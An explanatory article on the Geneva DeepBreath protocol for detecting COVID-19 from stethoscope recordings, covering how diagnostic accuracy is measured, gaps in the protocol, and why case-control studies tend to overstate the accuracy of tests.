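# Recognising COVID-19 from lung sounds with deep learning: the Geneva study protocol and how medical AI is validated

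## Lung sounds, COVID-19 tests and how diagnostic accuracy is measured

Auscultation means listening to the lungs or heart through the chest wall, usually with a stethoscope. It is cheap and harmless, and doctors, nurses and paramedics worldwide still use it two centuries after the French physician Laennec invented the stethoscope. Digital stethoscopes can record these sounds for a computer program to analyse. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups tried to train programs to recognise the infection from the sound of breathing or coughing. *Deep learning diagnostic and risk-stratification pattern detection for COVID-19* (Glangetas, Hartley and colleagues, 2021) describes one such project, which planned to record the chests of 1,000 people in Geneva. A program like this is a diagnostic test and has to meet the same standards as a swab or an X-ray. Those standards predate deep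 learning, and most of them require only arithmetic.

### What a stethoscope picks up

Air moving through the airways makes a soft rushing noise. Over most of the chest, healthy breathing sounds lie between roughly 100 and 1,000 hertz and weaken sharply at about 200, according to *Deep learning-based lung sound analysis for intelligent stethoscope* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Illness can muffle these sounds or add others, the most important of which are wheezes and crackles. A wheeze is a musical note lasting more than 80 milliseconds, made when air squeezes through a narrowed airway, mostly as the person breathes out. A crackle is a tiny pop lasting 5 to 15 milliseconds, typically made when a closed airway snaps open as the person breathes in.

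Wheezes and crackles can each have several causes. According to *Chest auscultation* (Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp, 2026), wheezes occur in asthma and bronchitis but also in smokers who feel well, and crackles can come from pneumonia, chronic lung disease or heart failure. Both sounds are also common in people who are not acutely ill. For *Prevalence and clinical associations of wheezes and crackles in the general population*, Aviles-Solis, Jácome and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,033 adults aged 40 or over in the Norwegian town of Tromsø and found wheezes or crackles in 28% of them. Crackles were four times as common in people aged 70 or over as in people in their forties. A recent infection made surprisingly little difference, with abnormal sounds in 26.5% of the 581 participants who reported a cold, bronchitis or other airway infection in the previous week.

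Doctors also disagree about what they hear. One reason is that the depth and speed of a patient's breathing change the sound, so a second listener may not hear the same thing as the first. But doctors also disagree when they hear the same recording. In *International perception of lung sounds*, Aviles-Solis, Vanbelle and colleagues gave 120 recordings to 28 listeners from seven countries, in groups of four. Within a group, listeners agreed on whether there were crackles in 65% to 87% of cases. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two people who both answer "no crackles" most of the time will often give the same answer. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.20 to 0.58. Differences in vocabulary explained some of the disagreement. The Russian doctors had learned more terms than the survey offered,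 and the Dutch doctors did not know how to classify a low, snoring sound that they call rhonchi.

Doctors' skill at identifying lung sounds is also a problem. Hafke-Dys, Bręborowicz and colleagues (2019), in *The accuracy of lung auscultation in the practice of physicians*, asked 185 doctors and medical students to label 24 recordings. A panel of eight specialists had kept only recordings they had no doubts about, so the set was, if anything, easy. Yet 59% of the answers contained none of the panel's labels, and among lung specialists the figure was 48%. The list of possible labels was long and made fine distinctions, and scores rose when the researchers merged similar classes. The researchers' affiliations include StethoMe, a stethoscope company, which stands to gain from such a result. Still, training a computer on doctors' labels also trains it on their errors. The alternative is to pair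 each recording with a laboratory result, or with what later happened to the patient, rather than with a doctor's label.

A digital stethoscope makes either approach possible. A sensor behind the diaphragm turns vibration into an electrical signal, an amplifier strengthens it, and a small processor sends it to a phone or computer. A colleague can then replay the sound or compare it with an earlier recording. Software can also draw the sound as a spectrogram, a picture with time running across and frequency running up, in which crackles appear as vertical lines and wheezes as horizontal ones. Aviles-Solis, Storvoll and colleagues (2020), in *The use of spectrograms improves the classification of wheezes and crackles*, found that medical students classified the sounds better when they could see spectrograms. The device still does not measure how deeply the patient breathes, as Melbye and colleagues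 point out, and somebody still has to put it in the right place and keep the room quiet. Different models also sound different, and Huang and colleagues warn that the differences may be enough to change how well an algorithm performs.

### What COVID-19 does to the lungs, and what the swab detects

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, often stays in the nose and throat. In some people it reaches the air sacs of the lungs and inflames them. This inflammation is called pneumonia, and it typically appears on a CT scan as hazy patches that radiologists call ground-glass opacities. Glangetas and colleagues estimate that around 80% of infections cause no symptoms or clear up after a few weeks of mild illness. The other 20% can progress rapidly to respiratory failure.

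Most infected people, then, may have little in their lungs to hear. *Chest X-Ray Findings in COVID-19 Patients Presenting to Primary Care* (2021) reported abnormalities in only 16.8% of primary care patients in Qatar who had an X-ray within three days of a positive swab. X-rays miss small changes, so some of the rest probably had mild pneumonia. But even pneumonia can be present without abnormal lung sounds. In *Lung Auscultation of Hospitalized Patients with SARS-CoV-2 Pneumonia via a Wireless Stethoscope*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) examined 30 hospital patients in Wuhan, all with changes in both lungs on CT. They heard no abnormal sounds in the ten moderate cases, some in three or four of the ten severe cases (the article gives both numbers), and some in all ten critical cases. This sample is very small, but *Galectin-1 as the new player in staging and prognosis of COVID-19* (2022)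 found a similar pattern in 210 patients, with widespread crackles in 48.5% of severe cases and 90% of critical ones.

It is unclear why the moderate cases had so few crackles. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scar tissue and thick secretions, which pathologists had found in the air sacs at autopsy, produce few crackles. This is not very convincing, because autopsies are done on people who died, and in Wuhan the patients closest to death were the ones who had crackles. Whatever the reason, lung sounds seem to follow the severity of the pneumonia much more closely than the presence of the virus. To detect a mild infection, a program would have to find a sign in the recording that human listeners do not notice, and the recording may not contain one.

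To train or judge such a program, researchers need a reference standard, the test or outcome that they take as the truth. For COVID-19 infection, this is usually RT-PCR (reverse transcription polymerase chain reaction) on a swab from the back of the nose. The laboratory converts any viral RNA into DNA, then copies the DNA until there is enough to detect. A positive result means that there was viral material in the nose, but doesn't show whether the lungs are affected. Glangetas and colleagues assume that RT-PCR detects 89.0% of infected people and correctly clears 99.7% of uninfected people. On those figures, a single round of swabs would miss about 22 of every 200 infected people, and their recordings would be wrongly labelled "negative" in the data.

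### Measuring accuracy: 1,000 people at a test site

The percentages just given for RT-PCR are its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. Suppose that 1,000 people come to a test site, 20% of them are infected, and a lung-sound program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% each.

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
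|---|---|---|---|
| Program raises an alarm | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Program gives the all-clear | 40 | 640 | 680 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The program correctly flags 160 of the 200 infected people, but it also flags 160 of the 800 uninfected people. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 160/320, or 50%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, here 640/680, or 94%. That figure is high partly because 80% of these people were uninfected to begin with. For the same reason, overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is a poor guide. The program is right about 800 of the 1,000 people, and labelling everyone "not infected" would be right just as often.

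Patients and doctors interpreting a result need the predictive values, which depend on both the test and how common the disease is. If 2% of people were infected instead of 20%, only about one positive result in thirteen would be correct. Melbye and colleagues cite a study of adults with acute cough in primary care that illustrates this with crackles. Doctors heard crackles in 59% of the 140 patients with pneumonia on X-ray and 7% of the 2,670 without. Although the specificity was good, at 93%, about 187 patients without pneumonia had crackles, compared with about 83 patients with it, so fewer than a third of the patients with crackles had pneumonia.

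A neural network usually gives each recording a score, and its developers choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. With a lower threshold, the program catches more infected people but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate infected from uninfected people across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen infected person has a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the imaginary test site there are 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.8 would mean that the infected person has the higher score in 128,000 of them.

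For comparison, *The diagnostic accuracy of lung auscultation in adult patients* (Arts, Lim and colleagues, 2020) pooled 34 studies of people listening with stethoscopes for acute chest conditions and found an AUC of 0.69, with a sensitivity of 37% and a specificity of 89%. Results varied widely between studies. For pneumonia alone, the sensitivity was 33%, so a normal-sounding chest is weak evidence of healthy lungs. An AUC does not change merely because a disease becomes rarer, which is convenient for comparing classifiers, but it means that the AUC alone cannot show how likely a patient with a positive result is to have the disease.

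### How a network learns, and from whom

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. For lung sounds, the input is often a spectrogram and the output is a score. Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights. The computer scores a recording, compares the score with the label (say, the RT-PCR result) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. The network isn't given a definition of a crackle, and it can use any pattern that goes along with the label, whether or not that pattern has to do with disease. A large network can even memorise its training examples and score almost perfectly on them while being useless on anyone else. Researchers therefore set some patients aside as a test set and measure performance only on those. This precaution is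 older than deep learning. Sackett and Haynes (2002), in *The architecture of diagnostic research*, call for it with a blood test whose only adjustable number is its cut-off, because investigators naturally choose the cut-off that works best on their own patients, and the test will do "a little or a lot worse" on a second group.

How patients are recruited matters just as much. A case-control study compares people who have the condition with people who do not, and the researchers know from the start who has it. A prospective cohort study enrols people before anyone knows their outcome and follows them until it is known. Either design may have a confounder, which is something linked to both the label and the recording that lets a classifier succeed without detecting the disease. For example, if the infected group is older, a classifier that has learned to recognise older lungs will appear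 to recognise COVID-19.

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as a new brand of stethoscope or a different mix of patients. It can change a test's sensitivity and specificity, which people tend to treat as fixed. Sackett and Haynes give the example of tenderness in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis, which had a specificity of 89% in primary care but 16% on surgical wards. Family doctors had tended to refer patients with the sign, so most ward patients without appendicitis had it too.

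### The order of questions

Sackett and Haynes divide diagnostic research into four questions, which they call phases, and follow one blood test through the first three. The test measures BNP, a substance whose level rises when the heart is under strain.

Phase I studies test whether results differ between people who have the disease and people who are healthy. At a British hospital, they differed so much that the two groups' ranges did not overlap. Phase II studies test whether people with a certain result are more likely to have the disease. Researchers can often use the same kind of data for this, and a Belgian group also got excellent figures using the cut-off that best separated severely ill patients from healthy controls. Such studies are quick and cheap, and a failure at this stage saves the cost of further research. But doctors can already tell severely ill patients from healthy people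 without a blood test, so these studies don't show whether the test would help them in practice.

A phase III study checks whether the test works in people whom a doctor might reasonably suspect of having the disease. All of them must have both the new test and the reference standard, and whoever reads one result must not know the other. When British general practitioners referred 126 patients with suspected heart failure for BNP measurement and a heart ultrasound, about a third had the condition, and the blood test did so much worse here that the investigators thought routine use unlikely to improve diagnosis. Melbye and colleagues, however, now rate blood tests of this family above crackles for diagnosing chronic heart failure. For a COVID-19 stethoscope, the suspected patients are the people queuing at the test site, many of whom have a cough or a fever from some other cause.

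Phase IV studies examine whether patients who have the test end up in better health than similar patients who do not, since even a correct diagnosis of a mild infection helps only if someone acts on it. Sometimes the answer is obvious, as when a correct diagnosis leads straight to a life-saving treatment. More often, especially for tests meant to find disease before it causes symptoms, Sackett and Haynes consider a randomised trial necessary, in which researchers decide by chance who has the test and then follow both groups.

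## The Geneva study protocol of 2021

A study protocol is a plan that researchers publish before their results, so that readers can later check whether they measured what they planned to. Glangetas and colleagues published theirs in BMC Pulmonary Medicine on 24 March 2021. Most of them worked at Geneva University Hospitals, many in paediatric emergency medicine, and the machine-learning specialists came from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Enrolment was due to start in October 2020 and last one or two months, so if it ran to schedule, the team had finished enrolling patients before publishing the plan. The ethics registration, number PB_2016-00500, dates from April 2020, before enrolment was due to start.

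The drawbacks of existing tests motivated the study. RT-PCR misses some infections, and when laboratories fall behind, results can arrive too late to be useful. CT scans help to predict who will get worse, but the scanners are expensive, expose patients to radiation and are mostly in large hospitals, so staff have to move infectious patients to them. Stethoscopes are portable, and Glangetas and colleagues hoped that a program attached to one could help to decide who needs a swab or a hospital bed, and perhaps let people monitor themselves at home. Two earlier studies of other sounds offered some support. One, using breaths and coughs recorded on an app, reached an AUC of about 0.70, and the other reported a sensitivity and specificity above 95% for coughs.

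### Who would take part

The investigators planned to enrol 1,000 consecutive patients aged 16 or over, meaning that staff would invite every eligible person in order of arrival rather than selecting cases. Anyone who qualified for a COVID-19 test was eligible, either because they had symptoms such as cough, fever, breathlessness or loss of smell, or because they had spent at least 15 minutes within 1.5 metres of an infected person. Some participants would therefore have no symptoms. Most would come from the screening sites, and the rest would be patients already in hospital with confirmed COVID-19. Recruiting from the hospital could bias the comparison because it would add sicker patients but no uninfected ones.

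The team excluded people on a ventilator or on more than 10 litres of oxygen a minute, because both treatments change the sound of breathing. They also excluded patients in intensive care, patients whom staff could not move to reach their backs, and anyone with a known or suspected immune deficiency or on immunotherapy.

In the diagnostic arm, a case-control study, the program has to distinguish infected from uninfected people. A participant counts as infected if any swab in the 14 days after enrolment is positive. This rule corrects some of the false negatives from the first swab, but only for people who have a second one. The protocol offered a second swab only to people who still had symptoms and still met the testing criteria. The rule can also create errors, because someone who catches the virus a week after the recording would count as infected even though their lungs were uninfected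 when recorded.

Everyone whose swabs stay negative is a control. Glangetas and colleagues chose not to record what other conditions the controls might have, because they wanted the controls to represent everybody who comes to a screening site. That aim is sensible, but if the program wrongly identified many controls as having COVID-19, nobody could check whether those people had asthma or bronchitis.

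The severity arm is a prospective cohort study of only the infected participants. The team planned to follow them to see who recovered at home, who went into hospital, and who needed intensive care or died. The team wanted 40 severe cases and worked backwards from that number to reach the total of 1,000.

### Making the recordings

Staff would use one model of electronic stethoscope, the Littmann 3200, and record at least 30 seconds at each of six places: the upper and lower back on both sides, and under each arm. They would leave out the front of the chest because the heart is loud there and they would have to stand where the patient breathes out. For 1,000 patients, one round of recordings would produce 6,000 files and at least 50 hours of sound.

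Hospital patients, including those who enrolled at a screening site and were admitted later, would have new recordings every 48 hours until they went home, moved to intensive care or died. These repeated recordings could show how the lungs change as the illness develops, but they also unbalance the dataset. An infected patient who spends ten days on the ward might contribute six sets, or 36 recordings, while each uninfected person contributes only six recordings.

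### From sound to numbers

DeepBreath, the program that would analyse the recordings, first turns the sound into a list of numbers by measuring the signal at regular intervals. The planned rate was 16 kHz, or 16,000 measurements a second, so 30 seconds of breathing would become 480,000 numbers. Each number would have 8 bits, enough for 256 levels.

These settings are odd. Digital sound can represent frequencies up to half the sampling rate, here 8,000 Hz, but the stethoscope's filter removes everything above 2,000 Hz. *DeepBreath* (Heitmann, Glangetas and colleagues, 2023), a study of children by much of the same team, used the same stethoscope and software but reports settings of 4,000 Hz and 16 bits. That rate fits the filter exactly, and 16 bits allow 65,536 levels. Perhaps the COVID-19 team meant to convert the files, or perhaps one of the papers is wrong. The number of levels could matter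 for faint sounds, because a quiet crackle might span only a few of the 256.

Next, a high-pass filter removes sound below 150 Hz, where the heart and chest muscles are loudest. This also removes the lowest part of the lung sound. The program then cuts the recording into overlapping windows 1 to 10 seconds long. For example, a 30-second recording yields 11 windows if each lasts 5 seconds and a new one starts every 2.5 seconds. An adult at rest takes about five seconds to breathe in and out, so a 5-second window holds roughly one breath and a 1-second window holds only part of one.

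The program then converts each window into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of sound that comes from speech recognition. The calculation has four steps.

1. The program divides the window into much shorter frames. Heitmann and colleagues use frames of 64 milliseconds, with a new one starting every 16 milliseconds. A Fourier transform then works out how much energy each frame has at each frequency. Longer frames separate neighbouring frequencies better but blur the timing, which is awkward for sounds as short as crackles.
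2. It adds up the energy within a few dozen bands that are equally wide on the mel scale, which imitates the way people hear pitch. A common formula for converting a frequency f in hertz is mel = 2595 × log10(1 + f/700). On this scale, the step from 150 to 250 Hz is almost three times as large as the step from 1,900 to 2,000 Hz, so low sounds get finer bands.
3. It takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, because hearing responds to ratios: a tenfold increase in energy adds the same amount whether the sound was faint or loud.
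4. It applies a cosine transform, which summarises the shape of the whole set of bands in a few numbers. For coefficient n, the program multiplies the value in band k (out of K) by cos(πn(k − ½)/K) and adds up the results.

The last step is easier to follow with only four bands. Suppose their logarithms are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the sound weakens steadily towards the high notes. For coefficient 0 all the weights are 1, and the result is 10, a measure of overall loudness. For coefficient 1 the weights are about 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, which compares low notes with high ones and gives about 3.2. Coefficient 2 compares the outer bands with the middle ones and gives exactly 0, because the values fall evenly. Later coefficients describe finer variation across the bands, and speech researchers commonly keep only the first 12 or 13.

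Turning up the volume of a recording changes only coefficient 0 of its MFCCs, because it adds the same amount to the logarithm of every band's energy, and the weights for each of the other coefficients add up to zero. But a stethoscope that muffles high frequencies lowers the upper bands, which shifts the other coefficients throughout the recording. A network could learn to recognise that shift, which is one good reason to use the same model of stethoscope for everyone.

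Heitmann and colleagues stop after the third step and give the network the logarithms. A likely reason is that both teams chose a kind of network that detects local patterns, whereas the cosine transform mixes all the bands into every coefficient.

### From numbers to a diagnosis

A thousand patients is a small number for deep learning, so Glangetas and colleagues planned to try data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training recordings. They would make some copies louder or quieter, shift the pitch of others, and move the starting point. The network should then learn to ignore these differences, which helps only if they are unrelated to the diagnosis. If COVID-19 changed the pitch of breathing slightly, random pitch shifts might train the network to ignore a sign of the disease.

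The network is a convolutional neural network, a type that computer scientists developed largely for images. The coefficients of successive frames form a grid, with time along one side. The network slides small blocks of weights across this grid, and each block gives a high value wherever the grid contains a certain pattern. Max pooling keeps only the highest value in each neighbourhood, so the exact timing of a sound matters less. During training, dropout switches off a random part of the network at every step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual patients.

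The last stage is a support vector machine, an older classification method. It treats the network's output for each example as a point in space and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The side of the boundary on which a new recording falls determines its class. The team planned one classifier to distinguish positive from negative swabs, and another to separate infected people who recovered at home from those who were hospitalised or died.

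### The analysis plan and its gaps

Glangetas and colleagues planned to use the AUC as the main measure of success. They would also report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with 95% confidence intervals, and compare the program with clinicians listening to a random selection of the same recordings. These are the right figures to report, but how informative they would be depends on several decisions that the published plan leaves open.

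The protocol's most important omission concerns how to divide the data. The team refer to training, validation and test sets, but do not specify that all of one patient's recordings must go into the same set. If they assigned recordings at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing, about three quarters of the patients with six recordings would end up in both sets. So would almost all ward patients, because they have repeated recordings. The network could then score well by recognising a patient's chest, or the noise of the room on that day, and recalling the label. Researchers in this field know about this danger, and the Geneva team may well have intended to split by patient, but the protocol should have said so.

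It is also unclear how the program would combine six recordings into one diagnosis. With 11 windows in each recording, it would produce 66 results per patient. Suppose that it called a patient infected whenever any of the six sites tested positive, and that each site had a specificity of 90%. If the errors were independent, only 53% of uninfected people would correctly test negative (0.9⁶). Real errors would overlap, so the true figure would be higher. Averaging the six scores instead would give quite different results. Heitmann and colleagues, by contrast, describe a second, simpler model that combines the scores from all the sites into one score per child.

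Glangetas and colleagues do not fix a classification threshold in advance, or set a minimum sensitivity that the program would need to be useful at a screening site. A support vector machine's natural threshold is its decision boundary, but researchers can choose a different one, for example if missing an infected person is worse than raising a false alarm.

One choice in the plan could inflate the results. The team would test the effect of each way of preparing the recordings and report the one with the best sensitivity and specificity. If they tried 20 equally good versions, and luck typically moved each measured AUC up or down by 0.03, the best would look between 0.05 and 0.06 better than it really was (somewhat less in practice, since all the versions share the same patients). Testing the chosen version on other patients would correct this, as it does for the cut-off of a blood test.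 Glangetas and colleagues instead propose to estimate over-optimism from the gap between training and validation performance. That gap would reveal a network that had memorised its training examples, but not one that scored best because it happened to suit the validation patients.

The team planned to collect everyone's age, sex, symptoms and medical history and compare these between the groups. They also did not plan to test whether DeepBreath does better than a basic model using only this information. If fever and loss of smell predict the swab result just as well, adding the recording does not improve the prediction.

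Finally, nobody outside Geneva would take part, so the study could not show how the program performs at another hospital. Glangetas and colleagues acknowledge three limitations: the study takes place in a single centre in a rich country with easy access to health care, it leaves out patients in intensive care, and its participants may have more acute symptoms and more abnormal lung sounds than people who see a family doctor.

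### What the team announced, and what it published

Public claims about the project's accuracy preceded the 2021 protocol. On 12 November 2020, Lustig Vijay (2020), in *Innovation At Geneva Health Forum*, described a prototype that could recognise pneumonia but was not yet precise enough to single out COVID-19. About a month later, EPFL's press release *AI now sees and hears COVID in your lungs* (2020) claimed that new algorithms could "accurately diagnose" the infection and predict how ill patients were likely to become. It added that first results suggested DeepBreath was "even able to detect asymptomatic COVID" from changes in the lungs that patients had not yet noticed. On 14 December, *New sight and sound algorithms to identify COVID-19 patterns* (2020), from the EPFL research centre EcoCloud, repeated the claim of accurate diagnosis.

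EPFL gave no accuracy figures and no number of patients. In February 2021, Swiss television reported that DeepBreath detected up to eight in ten people with a positive PCR test, according to Noticias Ponce's *Desarrollan un estetoscopio que detecta covid-19 por el sonido de la respiración* (2021). That is a sensitivity of up to 80%, reported without a specificity. Sensitivity alone doesn't show that a program works better than chance, because flagging 80% of all visitors at random would also detect about eight in ten infected people.

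Detecting infection in people without symptoms would be remarkable, given how little doctors hear even in many patients with pneumonia. To show this convincingly, researchers would have to compare infected and uninfected people who all felt well, because otherwise the program might be picking up coughs and laboured breathing. To show that it worked before symptoms began, they would also have to follow those people and record who fell ill and when. The Geneva plan would have enrolled some people who felt well, but the outcomes it lists are hospital admission, intensive care and death.

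The protocol is much more cautious than the press release. Glangetas and colleagues wrote that "no evidence exists for the potential of digital lung sounds" in early detection of COVID-19, and that it remained to be seen whether such a program could work as a screening tool. They may have drafted this in November 2020, but the reference list includes a document they consulted on 9 February 2021, after the television report. The "first results" most likely came from a small or informal test that the researchers did not count as evidence.

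As of December 2026, the results of the 1,000-person study do not seem to have been published. A PubMed search for PB_2016-00500 finds no results paper, and neither do web searches for that number or for the authors, but a preprint, thesis or registry entry may exist. It is also unclear how many people the team enrolled. According to Swissinfo's *New Swiss technologies listen out for Covid-19*, Alain Gervaix, the Geneva paediatrician who leads the project, and his colleagues had already collected "thousands of recordings of Covid patients". At six or eight recordings per visit, a few hundred patients would be enough to produce thousands.

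Disappointing results are less likely to be published than good ones, so the lack of published results is a reason for some doubt about the early claims. It is not strong evidence that DeepBreath failed, because research teams also abandon studies when money, time or patients run out. In a later protocol, *Deep learning diagnostic and severity-stratification for interstitial lung diseases*, Siebert, Hartley and colleagues (2023) write that the group has developed algorithms to detect lung diseases including COVID-19, and cite the 2021 protocol, which contains no results. They report a preliminary COVID-19 result for a program that analyses ultrasound images, an AUC of 0.90 in 150 patients, but none for lung sounds.

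Their own study concerns scarring of the lungs (interstitial lung disease) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), the long-term narrowing of the airways that smoking often causes. It reuses the name DeepBreath for a program that the team would train afresh on other patients. The new plan fills some of the gaps in the earlier one.

| | COVID-19 protocol | Protocol for chronic lung disease |
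|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,000 people at screening sites or on wards | 120 patients and 40 controls at one clinic |
| Controls | People with negative swabs | Clinic patients with normal lung function, matched for age |
| Stethoscope | Littmann 3200 | Eko CORE |
| Recording sites | 6, on the back and sides | 10, including the front |
| Sampling | 16 kHz, 8 bits | 4 kHz, 16 bits |
| Combining the sites | Not specified | One prediction per patient |
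| Patients from another centre | None | None |

Age matching removes one obvious confounder, and the diseases may be easier to hear through a stethoscope. Siebert and colleagues expect nearly all patients with the types of scarring they study to have crackles that sound like Velcro coming apart. But they acknowledge that the study cannot show whether DeepBreath would have found the disease earlier, because every patient already has a diagnosis. They also rule out using the program's output to diagnose or treat anyone at this stage.

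### The Pneumoscope

The Geneva team wanted to put DeepBreath into its own stethoscope, the Pneumoscope. According to the University of Geneva's *Le stéthoscope-médecin*, the project began in 2016, when the World Health Organization asked for new ways to fight childhood pneumonia. When Gervaix was explaining to his daughter how doctors listen for the disease, she suggested a version of the song-identification app Shazam for lungs. The Geneva engineering school HEPIA built the device, a small box that rests on the chest, records lung sounds and measures oxygen saturation, heart rate and temperature. A phone or tablet displays the results.

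A trial at Geneva University Hospitals (NCT06373939) is testing this hardware. According to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva listing, *Performance and Safety of the Pneumoscope Device in Adults and Children*, researchers plan to examine 225 people over the age of one, some healthy and some with lung disease, fever or low blood oxygen. It is a non-inferiority study, so the Pneumoscope only has to perform about as well as devices already on the European market. The listing, which still gave the status as "enrolling" in 2026, leaves artificial intelligence to "future applications". Success would therefore show that the device records sound and takes measurements properly, but not that any program can diagnose disease from that data. Diagnosis needs its own study, because Heitmann and colleagues trained and tested their version of DeepBreath only on Littmann recordings, and the Pneumoscope has a different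 microphone.

To sell the device in Europe, the manufacturer needs a CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU safety and performance rules. The University of Geneva expected the team to found a company, Onescope, in autumn 2021 and make certification its first task. Swisstech's undated article *Tracing the Sounds of the Lungs* gives the end of 2025 as the target and describes clinical trials in Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Web and news searches find no announcement of a CE mark as of December 2026. A small company's certificate can easily go unreported, but startup.ch's company profile, *Onescope SA*, also describes the Pneumoscope as still in development. The profile names pneumonia and asthma as example diseases.

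## Case-control studies and why they tend to overstate accuracy

The diagnostic arm of the Geneva study uses a case-control design. How much such designs overstate a test's accuracy depends mostly on where the researchers find the cases and controls, so their poor reputation in research on diagnostic tests is only partly deserved.

### One queue or two sources

Researchers who want recordings of 200 infected and 200 uninfected people can get them in two ways. In a nested case-control study, they record everyone in the queue at a test site, wait for the swab results, and keep the recordings of all the infected people and a random sample of the rest. Alternatively, they can record 200 patients on a COVID-19 ward and 200 healthy volunteers.

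Case-control sampling distorts accuracy little when cases and controls come from the same group of suspected patients. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, started with 1,295 consecutive patients whom doctors suspected of having a blood clot in a deep vein. They drew 400 smaller case-control samples from this group and recalculated the accuracy of two tests in each. The positive predictive value of one test, the D-dimer blood test, was 0.30 in the full group and typically 0.30 in the samples.

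Predictive values from such a sample do need a correction. At the imaginary test site of 1,000 people, a program with 80% sensitivity and specificity flags 160 of the 200 infected people. If the researchers include only 200 of the 800 uninfected people, the program flags about 40 of them, so 80% of the people it flags appear to be infected. But each sampled control represents four uninfected people at the site. Multiplying the 40 false positives by four gives 160, which lowers the positive predictive value to its true level of 50%.

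That correction is impossible for ward patients and volunteers, because they are not a known fraction of any one population. The two groups also differ in more than whether they have the disease. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the cases in case-control studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which raises sensitivity, and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", which raises specificity. Epidemiologists call this spectrum bias.

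The effect can be large. In an invented example, a program detects 90% of severe infections and 40% of mild ones, and it raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy people and 25% of people with another chest illness. At a test site where 20% of infections are severe and half of the uninfected people have another chest illness, its sensitivity is 50% and its specificity is 85%. If researchers instead compared severe cases with healthy volunteers, they would measure a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% for the same program.

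The problem is much older than AI and also affects laboratory tests. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of blood tests for a mosquito-borne virus. Tests for one type of antibody had a sensitivity of 93.1% and a specificity of 99.3% in case-control studies, but 83.2% and 96.1% in the other studies, most of which followed a cohort at least in part. The false-alarm rate was therefore more than five times as high outside the case-control studies.

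### How large the exaggeration is

Statisticians often compare studies of different tests using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a person with the disease tests positive divided by the odds that a person without it does. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, these odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the ratio is 16. A useless test has a ratio of 1. Researchers can estimate how many times larger the ratio tends to be in studies with a particular flaw than in studies without it.

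In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues made the best-known estimate of this bias by reviewing 184 diagnostic studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that they found case-control designs inflated performance about threefold compared with cohorts.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the analysis with 487 other studies. Studies of severe cases and healthy controls had a diagnostic odds ratio 4.9 times that of cohorts (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 37.3). This often-quoted figure rests on only five studies of two tests. The exaggeration was severe for one, a laboratory assay for certain bacterial infections, and much smaller for the other, a questionnaire about drinking. The 37 studies with other case-control designs had a diagnostic odds ratio only 1.1 times that of cohorts (0.4 to 3.4). This fits the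 idea that the extreme groups cause most of the exaggeration, although neither estimate is precise enough to prove it.

Later estimates fall in the same range. *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation* (Ban, Emparanza and colleagues, 2016) examined 287 validation studies of scoring systems that combine several symptoms, signs or test results. Case-control designs were associated with a ratio 2.2 times as large (interval 1.2 to 4.3). For machine learning, *Empirical assessment of bias in machine learning diagnostic test accuracy studies* gives a smaller factor of 1.27 (interval 0.97 to 1.66), so there may be no inflation. The factor was larger, 2.11, for the 28% of studies that did not report their design. Some of these may have been case-control studies, and researchers who leave out something so basic may well have made other mistakes.

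The table converts these factors into percentages for a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, assuming that both rise by the same amount.

| Estimate | Factor | Apparent sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Lijmer and colleagues, case-control designs | 3 | 87% |
| Rutjes and colleagues, severe cases and healthy controls | 4.9 | 90% |
| Rutjes and colleagues, other case-control designs | 1.1 | 81% |
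| Ban and colleagues, clinical prediction rules | 2.2 | 86% |
| *Empirical assessment of bias*, machine learning | 1.27 | 82% |

These are averages over very different tests, so they shouldn't be used to correct the result of a particular study. Recent reviews of medical AI show how much the gap varies. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* finds little difference between studies of selected and unselected patients, with a sensitivity of 89% against 85% and a specificity of 93% against 92%. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* reviews programs that look for heart attacks in electrical recordings of the heart. Their pooled sensitivity was 92.3% in retrospective studies and 66.2% in prospective ones. A retrospective study is not necessarily a case-control study, and the studies also differed in their programs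 and hospitals, so the design may explain only part of that gap.

Case-control studies probably overstate accuracy more for lung sounds than for most other tests. Lung sounds seem to follow the severity of pneumonia so closely that their sensitivity depends heavily on which patients the researchers choose.

### LungPass in Belarus

LungPass is a wireless stethoscope whose phone app classifies each recording as normal, crackles or wheeze. *Automated lung sound analysis using the LungPass platform* (Lapteva, Kharevich and colleagues, 2021) tested it at two hospitals in and around Minsk. Healthy Networks, the company behind LungPass, paid for the study and employed many of the researchers.

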